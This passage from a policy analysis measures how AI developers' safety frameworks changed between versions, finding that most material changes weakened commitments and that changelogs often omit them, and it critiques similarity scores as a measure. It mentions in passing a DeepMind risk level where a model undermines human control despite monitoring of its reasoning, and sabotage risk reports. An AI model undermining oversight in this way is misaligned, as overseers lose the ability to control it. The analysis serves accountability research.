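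The 31 versions form 19 pairs. Anthropic published redlines for five of them, and Zhu left those out of the main analysis because a redline shows every edit. Zhu checked one of these redlines, RSP 3.0 to 3.1, and found that it marked all five material changes. Zhu also left out two other pairs. Of the remaining twelve, eight have a changelog or a prose account. The other four are all from xAI, which published no account of any revision. The twelve pairs produced 710 commitment instances, counting old and new commitments.

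### Most changes to old commitments loosened them

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75 percent, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The table shows the number of changes in each pair and how well the developer's account covered them:

| Version pair | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified | Not identified even by type |
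|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
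| xAI, four pairs | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

(The total of 306 leaves out one of the DeepMind changes in the table.)

Some revisions removed major commitments or specific figures. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it couldn't meet its own safety procedures in time. In version 2.0 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". In June 2026 xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers on the MASK test, and replaced it with general criteria for acceptable risk. DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

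The figure of 75 percent is a share of the commitments that changed materially, not of all commitments. The earlier versions in the twelve pairs contained 536 commitments. In the next version, about 43 percent of them were weaker, gone or relocated, about 14 percent were stronger, and the remaining 43 percent had not changed materially.

It also leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added. If we include them, the 230 make up 48 percent of all material changes. A new commitment may be vague or trivial, so additions don't cancel out losses one for one, but ignoring them makes the revisions look more one-sided than they were. The clearest case is Meta's 2026 framework, in which Meta added 57 commitments, more than twice as many as it changed.

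The direction of the changes to old commitments is still fairly robust. Excluding the changes that went both ways lowers the share from 75 to 70 percent, and excluding any one developer leaves it between 67 and 78 percent. But Zhu weights every commitment equally, so abandoning a promise to pause training counts as much as no longer naming a committee.

### What the revision accounts leave out

The eight pairs with an account have 392 material changes, including additions. Developers fully identified 140 of them and partly identified 134. They did not identify the other 118 at all. Depending on whether partial announcements count, the share of changes missing from the accounts is:

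strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ material changes = 252 ÷ 392 = 64%

lenient rate = silent ÷ material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

Both rates depend on how finely a researcher divides the text. If a developer describes a section with six changed promises in one vague sentence, each promise counts separately. When Zhu instead counted a whole section as announced if the account fully identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

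Under the strict count, developers failed to fully identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. Under the lenient count, the figures are 33 and 30 percent, a gap that could easily be chance. Zhu's counts show why the two methods disagree:

| Type of change | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
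| Weakened, removed or relocated (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Added (151) | 38% | 35% | 27% |

Developers failed to mention weakened commitments about as often as strengthened ones. But when they did mention a weakened commitment, they were less likely to say whether it had become weaker or stronger. A typical example is Microsoft's use of the word "adjusting", which doesn't indicate either.

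Zhu considers two explanations for the gaps in the changelogs. The people who write a changelog may describe the changes they set out to make and overlook the rest, but this wouldn't explain why the gaps depend on the direction of the change. Or organizations may readily describe what they add and say less about what they loosen. Zhu thinks the second explanation fits better, but doesn't conclude that anyone meant to hide anything. Since the gap disappears under the lenient count, the evidence suggests vague wording more than omission.

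Even the strict gap is less certain than Zhu's p-value of 0.022 suggests. That value means chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2 percent of the time. But the test treats all 241 changes as independent, even though changes in the same revision share one account and probably the same writers. Zhu raises this objection to a similar test elsewhere in the paper.

A cruder test is to count pairs, and the gap has the expected direction in seven of the eight. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 7 percent of the time. Four of the pairs have four or fewer strengthened commitments, so a single change could reverse the result in some of them.

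Longer accounts were not clearly better. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is about 14,000 words long and left 67 percent of the changes not fully identified. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more changes, with a correlation of −0.58 between the number of items and the share of changes not fully identified. That share was 57 percent for OpenAI's twelve items and 86 percent for Microsoft's six. With only eight pairs, this correlation could be due to chance, as could the difference between changelogs (61 percent) and prose accounts (70 percent).

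Accounts also did not improve after SB 53 took effect. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67 percent for the five after it. This is weak evidence about the law's effect, because one of the later revisions is by Naver, a South Korean company that the law may not cover. The duty may also apply to Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which closely follows the wording of SB 53, rather than to the RSP, which Zhu traced.

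### How reliable the coding is

No second person coded the changes independently. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first coded them using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the others. Claude coded all the rows three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of these runs disagreed with the existing code. New copies of Claude then coded those 249 rows without seeing the earlier answers, and Zhu settled the remaining disagreements.

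The re-examination lowered the lenient rate, one of the main results, from 53 to 30 percent, mainly because Zhu moved 84 rows from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The 30 percent figure therefore depends heavily on how specific a mention must be to count as partial.

Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows. Zhu measured how well they matched the final codes with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

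alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Results below 0.667 are usually considered too weak even for tentative conclusions.

| Question | Alpha for each model |
|---|---|
| Is the change material? | 0.94 and 1.00 |
| Did the commitment get stronger or weaker, or disappear? | 0.92 and 0.92 |
| Is the change announced, partially announced or silent? | 0.59 and 0.60 |

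The finding that most changes loosened commitments is therefore better supported than the findings about disclosure. The share of loosened commitments in the sample was 77 and 78 percent by the two models' codes and 85 percent by Zhu's. The strict rates were 52 and 55 percent by the models' codes and 58 percent by Zhu's.

Most disagreements about disclosure were over whether a change was fully or only partially announced. The gap between weakened and strengthened commitments depends on this distinction, which is another reason to treat the gap as tentative.

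Agreement among Claude models also can't reveal mistakes that they all make, a problem noted earlier for language models reading 10-Ks. The models were also judging their own maker, Anthropic, whose two revisions contain 165 of the 392 changes with an account, or 42 percent. A coder from another company's family of models would have been a useful check, and other researchers can add one because Zhu has released the texts, codes and reasons.

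### The reasons developers give

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the old one and listed cases in which it had fallen short. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff wanted more time to draw out everything the model could do. Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. It concluded it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its compliance.

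A longer interval between tests is a weaker commitment, but the policy could still be safer if the tests are better. Zhu's coding covers only what a developer has committed to do, so it can't be used to judge whether a change was wise.

Anthropic gave broader reasons for version 3.0, a complete rewrite. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also said it was replacing some promises about what it would do alone with ones that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". Other measures became recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, the new policy commits Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports and the roadmap of safety goals. The announcement showed that Anthropic had loosened its promises to pause, but didn't mention that it had dropped a commitment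 to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

The stated reasons for smaller revisions are often brief. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which readers had found ambiguous. It revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 and the one for AI research in version 3.4, both times "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from this phrase whether the thresholds became easier or harder to reach. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to share full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance, as before. In the summary on its website, Anthropic states this change clearly but gives no reason for it.

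Anthropic publishes more material on changes to its framework than other companies do. Besides the redlines and the website, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a changelog going back to 2023, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the policy changed since the previous report. But Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, the policy's largest revision.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises a sharper focus on the most important risks, stronger requirements for reducing them and clearer guidance on testing and governance. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) itself reflects this focus by concentrating on three categories of capability.

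By Zhu's count, however, OpenAI loosened 30 of the 32 existing commitments it materially changed. Both descriptions can be true if the stronger requirements are among the ten commitments OpenAI added, or if they matter more than those it loosened. OpenAI disclosed at least one important loosening in its changelog, where it wrote that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones.

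Other developers gave even shorter explanations. Microsoft said it had changed how often it reviews its framework to match its regulatory obligations. DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities in the same revision that removed the "2x". Naver said it was replacing a single test based on a model's performance with separate criteria for context, use and impact.

### Weaker text and actual practice

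Stelling and colleagues raised the problem of weakening frameworks before Zhu measured it. In a study done at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, they scored the twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A developer that adopted all the best practices in the twelve frameworks would have scored 54 percent.

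These scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and at least six of the twelve developers have since published new versions. Stelling and colleagues also listed changes to the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, the two that were revised during the study. They concluded that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell weakening from reasonable adaptation without changelogs.

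Zhu took some of the worked examples for the coding from their lists. In its 2025 revision, DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". It also changed how it would update its safety cases, the documents in which it argues that a model is safe enough. It had said that they "will be updated through red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, but now said that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

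Stelling and colleagues caution that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does. DeepMind's councils may still meet, and its staff may update every safety case. A company can also fall short of a commitment without changing its text, as Anthropic did when it missed its own testing deadline.

Anthropic's promises to pause show how much a framework's text and a company's practice can differ. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model became too capable for its security measures. In version 3.0, it promised to delay development only in some situations, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors. In version 3.1, it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

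In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its chief executive announced the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Someone who had read only the successive versions of the policy might have expected Anthropic to become less willing to hold models back, though the deleted promise was about pausing training rather than releases.

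## What similarity scores would and would not show about AI safety frameworks

Zhu traced commitments one by one and did not calculate similarity scores. No other published study appears to have calculated them for successive safety frameworks either. Zhu considered counting every textual edit, but rejected the idea because such a count treats a rewording the same as a changed obligation. That objection applies to similarity scores too. Still, they cost almost nothing to compute, and a researcher could use them to answer some narrower questions:

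| Question about a framework | Can a similarity score answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the developer replace the file without changing its label? | Yes, if the text changed |
| Was the revision a rewrite or a light edit? | Yes |
| Which sections changed most? | Yes, if the program matches sections by content |
| Did a yearly review lead to any changes? | Yes, but not whether the review took place |
| Did a commitment become weaker or stronger? | No |
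| Did a missing commitment move to another document? | No |
| Is the developer keeping its commitments? | No |

### Finding where to look

A researcher who downloads every framework once a week can score each new file against the last one. Any score below 1 means the text has changed, even if the version label hasn't. Comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, takes less computation and also detects changes to links and images.

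Neither method shows whether a change matters. Among the nine file replacements that Zhu found, OpenAI changed the style of its dashes, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's name, and Meta narrowed the range of models its framework covers. All of these new files would score close to 1 against the ones they replaced.

Telling rewrites from light edits is most useful when a developer doesn't publish an account of what it changed. xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing one. Zhu found one material change in the first revision, 34 in the second, nine in the third and 44 in the fourth. Similarity scores would probably have ranked the revisions in much the same order, since changing more commitments usually means changing more words. A reader with time to check only one revision would then have chosen the fourth, which had the most material changes.

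To find out which sections changed, the program has to match them by content. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), section 4 covers misalignment, which here means models that become difficult to control. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) covers that material in section 3 and governance in section 4. A program that matched sections by number would report that section 4 had been completely rewritten.

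A program that matched sentences would report almost no change in the definition of the first misalignment level, which moved to a new place but differs only in using "discover" instead of "work out". But the commitment attached to that definition became stronger. DeepMind called the misalignment section "illustrative only" in version 3.0, while in version 3.1 it says it "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of models that reach this level.

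A yearly comparison can show whether a review led to new text, but a developer may review its framework carefully and decide to leave it alone. DeepMind wrote in version 3.0 that its framework "will be updated at least once a year", and in version 3.1 that it "will be reviewed". A framework that stayed identical for a year would break the first promise but might not break the second.

This edit changes one word in a 35-word sentence, so the cosine similarity of the two versions is 0.98. The edit isn't among the six changes listed in DeepMind's changelog. It may only correct a loose choice of word, because both versions go on to say that DeepMind "may" update its thresholds and methods after assessing them. The similarity score can't show whether the edit is only a correction.

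### A threshold that lost its number

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) includes a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and describes the result as "AI progress substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 changes the phrase to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Without the figure and the dates, DeepMind has more room to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

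If we count "e.g.", "2x" and "2020-2024" as one word each, the old phrase has nine different words and the new one has seven. They share six, so:

cosine similarity = 6 ÷ (√9 × √7) = 0.76

Jaccard similarity = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60

Now suppose DeepMind had kept the figure and the dates and only changed the style, to "AI advancing much faster (e.g. 2x) than it did in 2020-2024". This phrase has eleven words and shares four with the original:

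cosine similarity = 4 ÷ (√9 × √11) = 0.40

Jaccard similarity = 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25

The harmless paraphrase scores much lower than the edit that removed the number. The gap becomes wider if the program keeps only dictionary words, as Loughran and McDonald do with 10-Ks, because it then deletes "e.g.", "2x" and "2020-2024" before comparing the phrases:

| Compared with the phrase in version 2.0 | Cosine | Jaccard | Cosine, dictionary words only | Jaccard, dictionary words only |
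|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's actual edit | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Removing figures makes sense for 10-Ks, but in a safety framework the figure may be the most important part of the sentence.

DeepMind also changed the same threshold from covering a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, in version 2.0, to covering one that "has been used" to do so, in version 3.0. On a literal reading, a model that could accelerate AI development no longer meets the threshold until somebody has used it that way. All these edits together would lower the cosine similarity of a 5,000-word framework by only about 0.00001, using the earlier approximation for small edits.

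Version 3.1 repeats the threshold from version 3.0 exactly. Someone who compared only those two versions would get a perfect similarity score for the threshold and wouldn't learn that it once included a number. A researcher should therefore also compare each new version with the oldest one available.

Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit on acceptable risk gives outsiders a reference point for seeing when a standard weakens. The "2x" was a rough reference point of this kind. Now that it is gone, DeepMind could require a larger acceleration without changing the text.

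### A light edit and a full rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced *Version 3.0* (2026) after about five weeks. The redline shows fifteen edits. Six were editorial, such as the new date, and the other nine produced five material changes. Of the 61 commitments that Zhu traced, 56 kept their substance, four became weaker and one was new.

A high similarity score would correctly indicate that this was a light edit, but it would not show that every existing commitment that changed materially became weaker.

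One change affects which internal models Anthropic has to cover in its Risk Reports, its regular assessments of the dangers of its models. In version 3.0, a report had to cover an internal model that could pose significant risks "above and beyond those posed by our public models". Version 3.1 instead compares the model's risks with those of "models that are covered by a prior Risk Report".

Suppose Anthropic's last report covered an internal model that was riskier than any public one, and the company then builds another internal model that is just as risky. Under version 3.0, the next report has to cover the new model. Under version 3.1, it may not have to, because the new model adds no risk beyond that of a model in an earlier report. The edit can also require more coverage. If Anthropic has released a riskier public model since its last report, the new rule would require the next report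 to cover an equally risky internal model, while the old rule would not.

The two full sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.84, so a program that lists only sentences scoring below 0.75 would miss the change. Zhu found that Anthropic's written accounts didn't mention the change, so only readers of the redline could see it.

The largest edit was in a different section, where Anthropic replaced a single sentence defining its threshold for automated AI research with two paragraphs and a footnote. On its website, Anthropic explained this edit at some length and said that neither of its two main updates would "significantly change the substance of the policy". A reader who ranked the sections by similarity would therefore have looked first at a change that Anthropic had already explained.

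Even that change is hard to classify as weaker or stronger. The old threshold was the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. The new one compares the pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If progress without such help would now be faster than in 2018–2024, the new threshold is harder to reach. But models can now also reach it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

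The change from version 2.2 to version 3.0 was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place. In version 3.0, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

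Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of them, strengthened four and left nine materially unchanged. It also added 26 new ones. A low similarity score would correctly identify a rewrite, but it would not distinguish the lost promises to pause from the new duty to publish Risk Reports.

Cosine and Jaccard scores don't depend on which version came first. If Anthropic had published the two versions in the opposite order, most of the losses would have been gains, but the scores would be the same.

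To judge the exchange, someone has to decide how good or bad each change is. GovAI, an AI governance research group, does this in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It welcomes the Risk Reports and the roadmap of safety goals because they increase transparency, though both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

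The rewrite also shows why scores can't identify commitments that have moved to another document. Version 2.2 had a detailed passage on security audits, with independent checks of Anthropic's risk assessments and tests by expert outside hackers. Zhu found its closest surviving counterpart in a separate document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which has a shorter statement that the company regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. In a score for the main policy, the passage would count as deleted. A program that searched the other document for copied text would probably miss the counterpart too, because the two passages share so few phrases.

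Moving a sentence within a document can change what a company commits to. In version 3.0, a table lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the industry in the next. If Anthropic moved a sentence from the plans to the recommendations, the word counts would stay the same, but the company would no longer be promising to do what the sentence describes.

A low similarity score is not a reliable sign that a particular framework was weakened. About three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments loosened them, so a low score could suggest weakening, much as similarity scores for 10-Ks can predict losses because most changes to them are negative. But the share of changes that loosened a commitment ranged from 38 to 94 percent among the eight revisions with a revision account. The lowest share was for DeepMind's version 3.1, which has a new governance section,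 a glossary and a merged chapter on misalignment. This rewriting was not a sign of overall weakening, since DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

### Why the 10-K method does not carry over

Cohen and colleagues scored 327,130 filings, while developers had published only 19 pairs of framework versions by September 2026. Sorting those pairs into fifths would put about four in each group. Eight of the 19 are Anthropic's, so a comparison of changers with non-changers would depend heavily on one company's habits. Statistical methods are better suited to collections like the more than a million privacy policies that Amos and colleagues (2021) gathered. Zhu describes their work as the closest precedent in method.

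The 19 pairs also leave out cases where a developer left its framework unchanged for a year, which matter most for the question of neglect. A company has to file a 10-K every year, even if it has nothing new to report, so researchers can observe an unchanged report. An AI developer normally issues a new version only when it has decided to change something, so a year without changes produces no pair to compare.

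The time between versions varies too. xAI published two drafts ten days apart, and Naver took more than two years to replace its first framework. Some of Anthropic's versions lasted less than a month, so changes that another company would publish together are spread over several pairs of consecutive versions.

A researcher can solve both problems by comparing the versions in force on the same date each year. On September 1, 2025, Anthropic's policy was version 2.2, and a year later it was version 3.4. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was the same version on both dates, so its score would be 1. But OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework between those dates, so a score of 1 wouldn't mean that OpenAI's commitments as a whole had stayed the same.

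Another difficulty is that frameworks, unlike 10-Ks, have no fixed sections. Each AI developer chooses its own structure and may change it. Zhu sorted commitments into nine categories, such as thresholds, test methods, security and governance. These categories could replace fixed sections, but somebody would have to read each commitment to categorize it.

The only English version of Naver's first framework is a summary page, so a score comparing it with the full 2026 document would mostly reflect the difference in length. Zhu warns that even the count of added commitments is too high for this pair.

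Measures that ignore deletions, such as stickiness and simBERT, are a poor choice for safety frameworks, where a deleted promise may be the most important change.

The most serious gap is that AI safety frameworks have no independent test like the later share prices and earnings that Cohen and colleagues used for 10-Ks. Some AI developers have publicly traded parent companies, but a new threshold in a safety framework is unlikely to measurably affect the share price of a company as large as Microsoft.

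Missed commitments, safety incidents and fines would be more relevant outcomes. Few cases of these are known so far, and a developer may not disclose a missed commitment. A researcher could check whether low similarity scores go with high counts of material changes in Zhu's data. That would test whether the scores measure the amount of revision, but not whether the revisions made anyone safer.

### When an unchanged framework is a warning

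Brown and Tucker's reasoning about the MD&A implies that an unchanged safety framework is a warning sign only if the developer's models, or the risks around them, have changed.

Managers write the MD&A to explain the past year, so a very different year should produce a different text. A framework, by contrast, sets rules in advance. If it requires stronger security for any model above a certain threshold, a developer can build such a model and apply the rule without changing the text. In that case, unchanged text would be a sign that the framework was well designed.

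The warning should therefore depend on whether the models have outgrown the rules. DeepMind's version 2.0 describes a level at which a model could undermine human control even while people monitor its written reasoning. It has no safeguard for this level, only an entry that begins "Future work", and version 3.0 has exactly the same entry. The unchanged entry is of little concern if DeepMind's models are far from the level, but it would be alarming if they were close. Version 3.1 replaces the level with a lower one for misalignment and relies on the thresholds for AI research to cover the more severe risks.

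To find out how much has changed, a researcher could record the following for each developer on the two dates:

| What may have changed | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| What the models can do | Results of the developer's best model on the same tests, run in the same way |
| How close they are to a threshold | Thresholds that the developer says a model has reached or that it can no longer confidently rule out |
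| How the developer uses them | New access to sensitive systems, or more work done without supervision |
| Risks from outside | Incidents, new ways around safeguards, and models released by competitors |

The tests need to be hard enough that the older model scores well below 100 percent, so that the newer one has room to score higher.

The researcher also needs a rule for how much change is enough, and developers' own rules for retesting their models are a good starting point. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework required a full assessment of a model that was notably better on automated tests in risky areas. It defined this as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Six months of improvements to an existing model also triggered an assessment.

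Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule in version 3.0, but an outside researcher could still apply it to every developer that discloses enough about its training, and would have to rely on test results for the others. DeepMind's version 3.1 has a looser rule, based on whether a model has improved enough to undermine the reasons for considering its risks acceptable.

Anthropic's record shows how such a check might work. Version 2.2 of its safety framework was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out confidently. The check would have produced a warning, because the text stayed the same for nine months while the models moved much closer to a limit.

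The warning would have been a good reason to investigate but poor evidence of neglect, because a closer look would have given a more favorable picture. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for each future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy.

An unchanged rule can also come to require less of a developer. Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework lets the company consider the safeguards on similar models from other companies when it decides whether to release a model. If those models have few safeguards, DeepMind's release probably adds little risk. If competitors then removed some of their safeguards, DeepMind could release a less protected model under the same text. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken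 across the industry. To detect this, a researcher has to follow competitors' safeguards as well as DeepMind's wording.

### A procedure for comparing versions

A researcher who wants to use similarity scores without relying on them too much could proceed as follows:

1. Save every framework, related document and revision account at least once a week, with its date, source and hash. Old versions can be hard to recover. Zhu had to get fourteen files from the Internet Archive, and could not retrieve three other versions at all. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, already logs changes to AI companies' policies in its AI Policy Watchtower, including changes that the companies did not announce.

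2. Extract the text and run a word-by-word "diff". Keep figures, dates and small words such as "may", "or" and "not". Check surprising edits against the original file. In one OpenAI file, for example, a passage appears twice in the extracted text because of overlapping text in the PDF, and a program would report the corrected file as a deletion.

3. Match the sections by content and score each pair. Start reading where the scores are lowest, but go on to read every edit. For version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, that means reading only fifteen.

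4. List the commitments in the old version and look for each one in the new version and in the developer's other documents. Then list the commitments that appear only in the new version.

5. Ask two people to decide independently whether each change is material and whether it makes the commitment weaker or stronger. They should do this before reading the developer's revision account, so that its explanations don't influence them. Changes that go both ways, of which Zhu found 54, should have their own category.

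6. Compare the results with the revision account, and note which changes it leaves out or describes without saying whether they weaken or strengthen a commitment.

7. Record how the developer's models and the outside risks changed over the same period.

8. Publish the counts together with the old and new wording of every material change. The similarity score belongs in a note, with the measure and cleaning rules used, as a guide to where the text changed.
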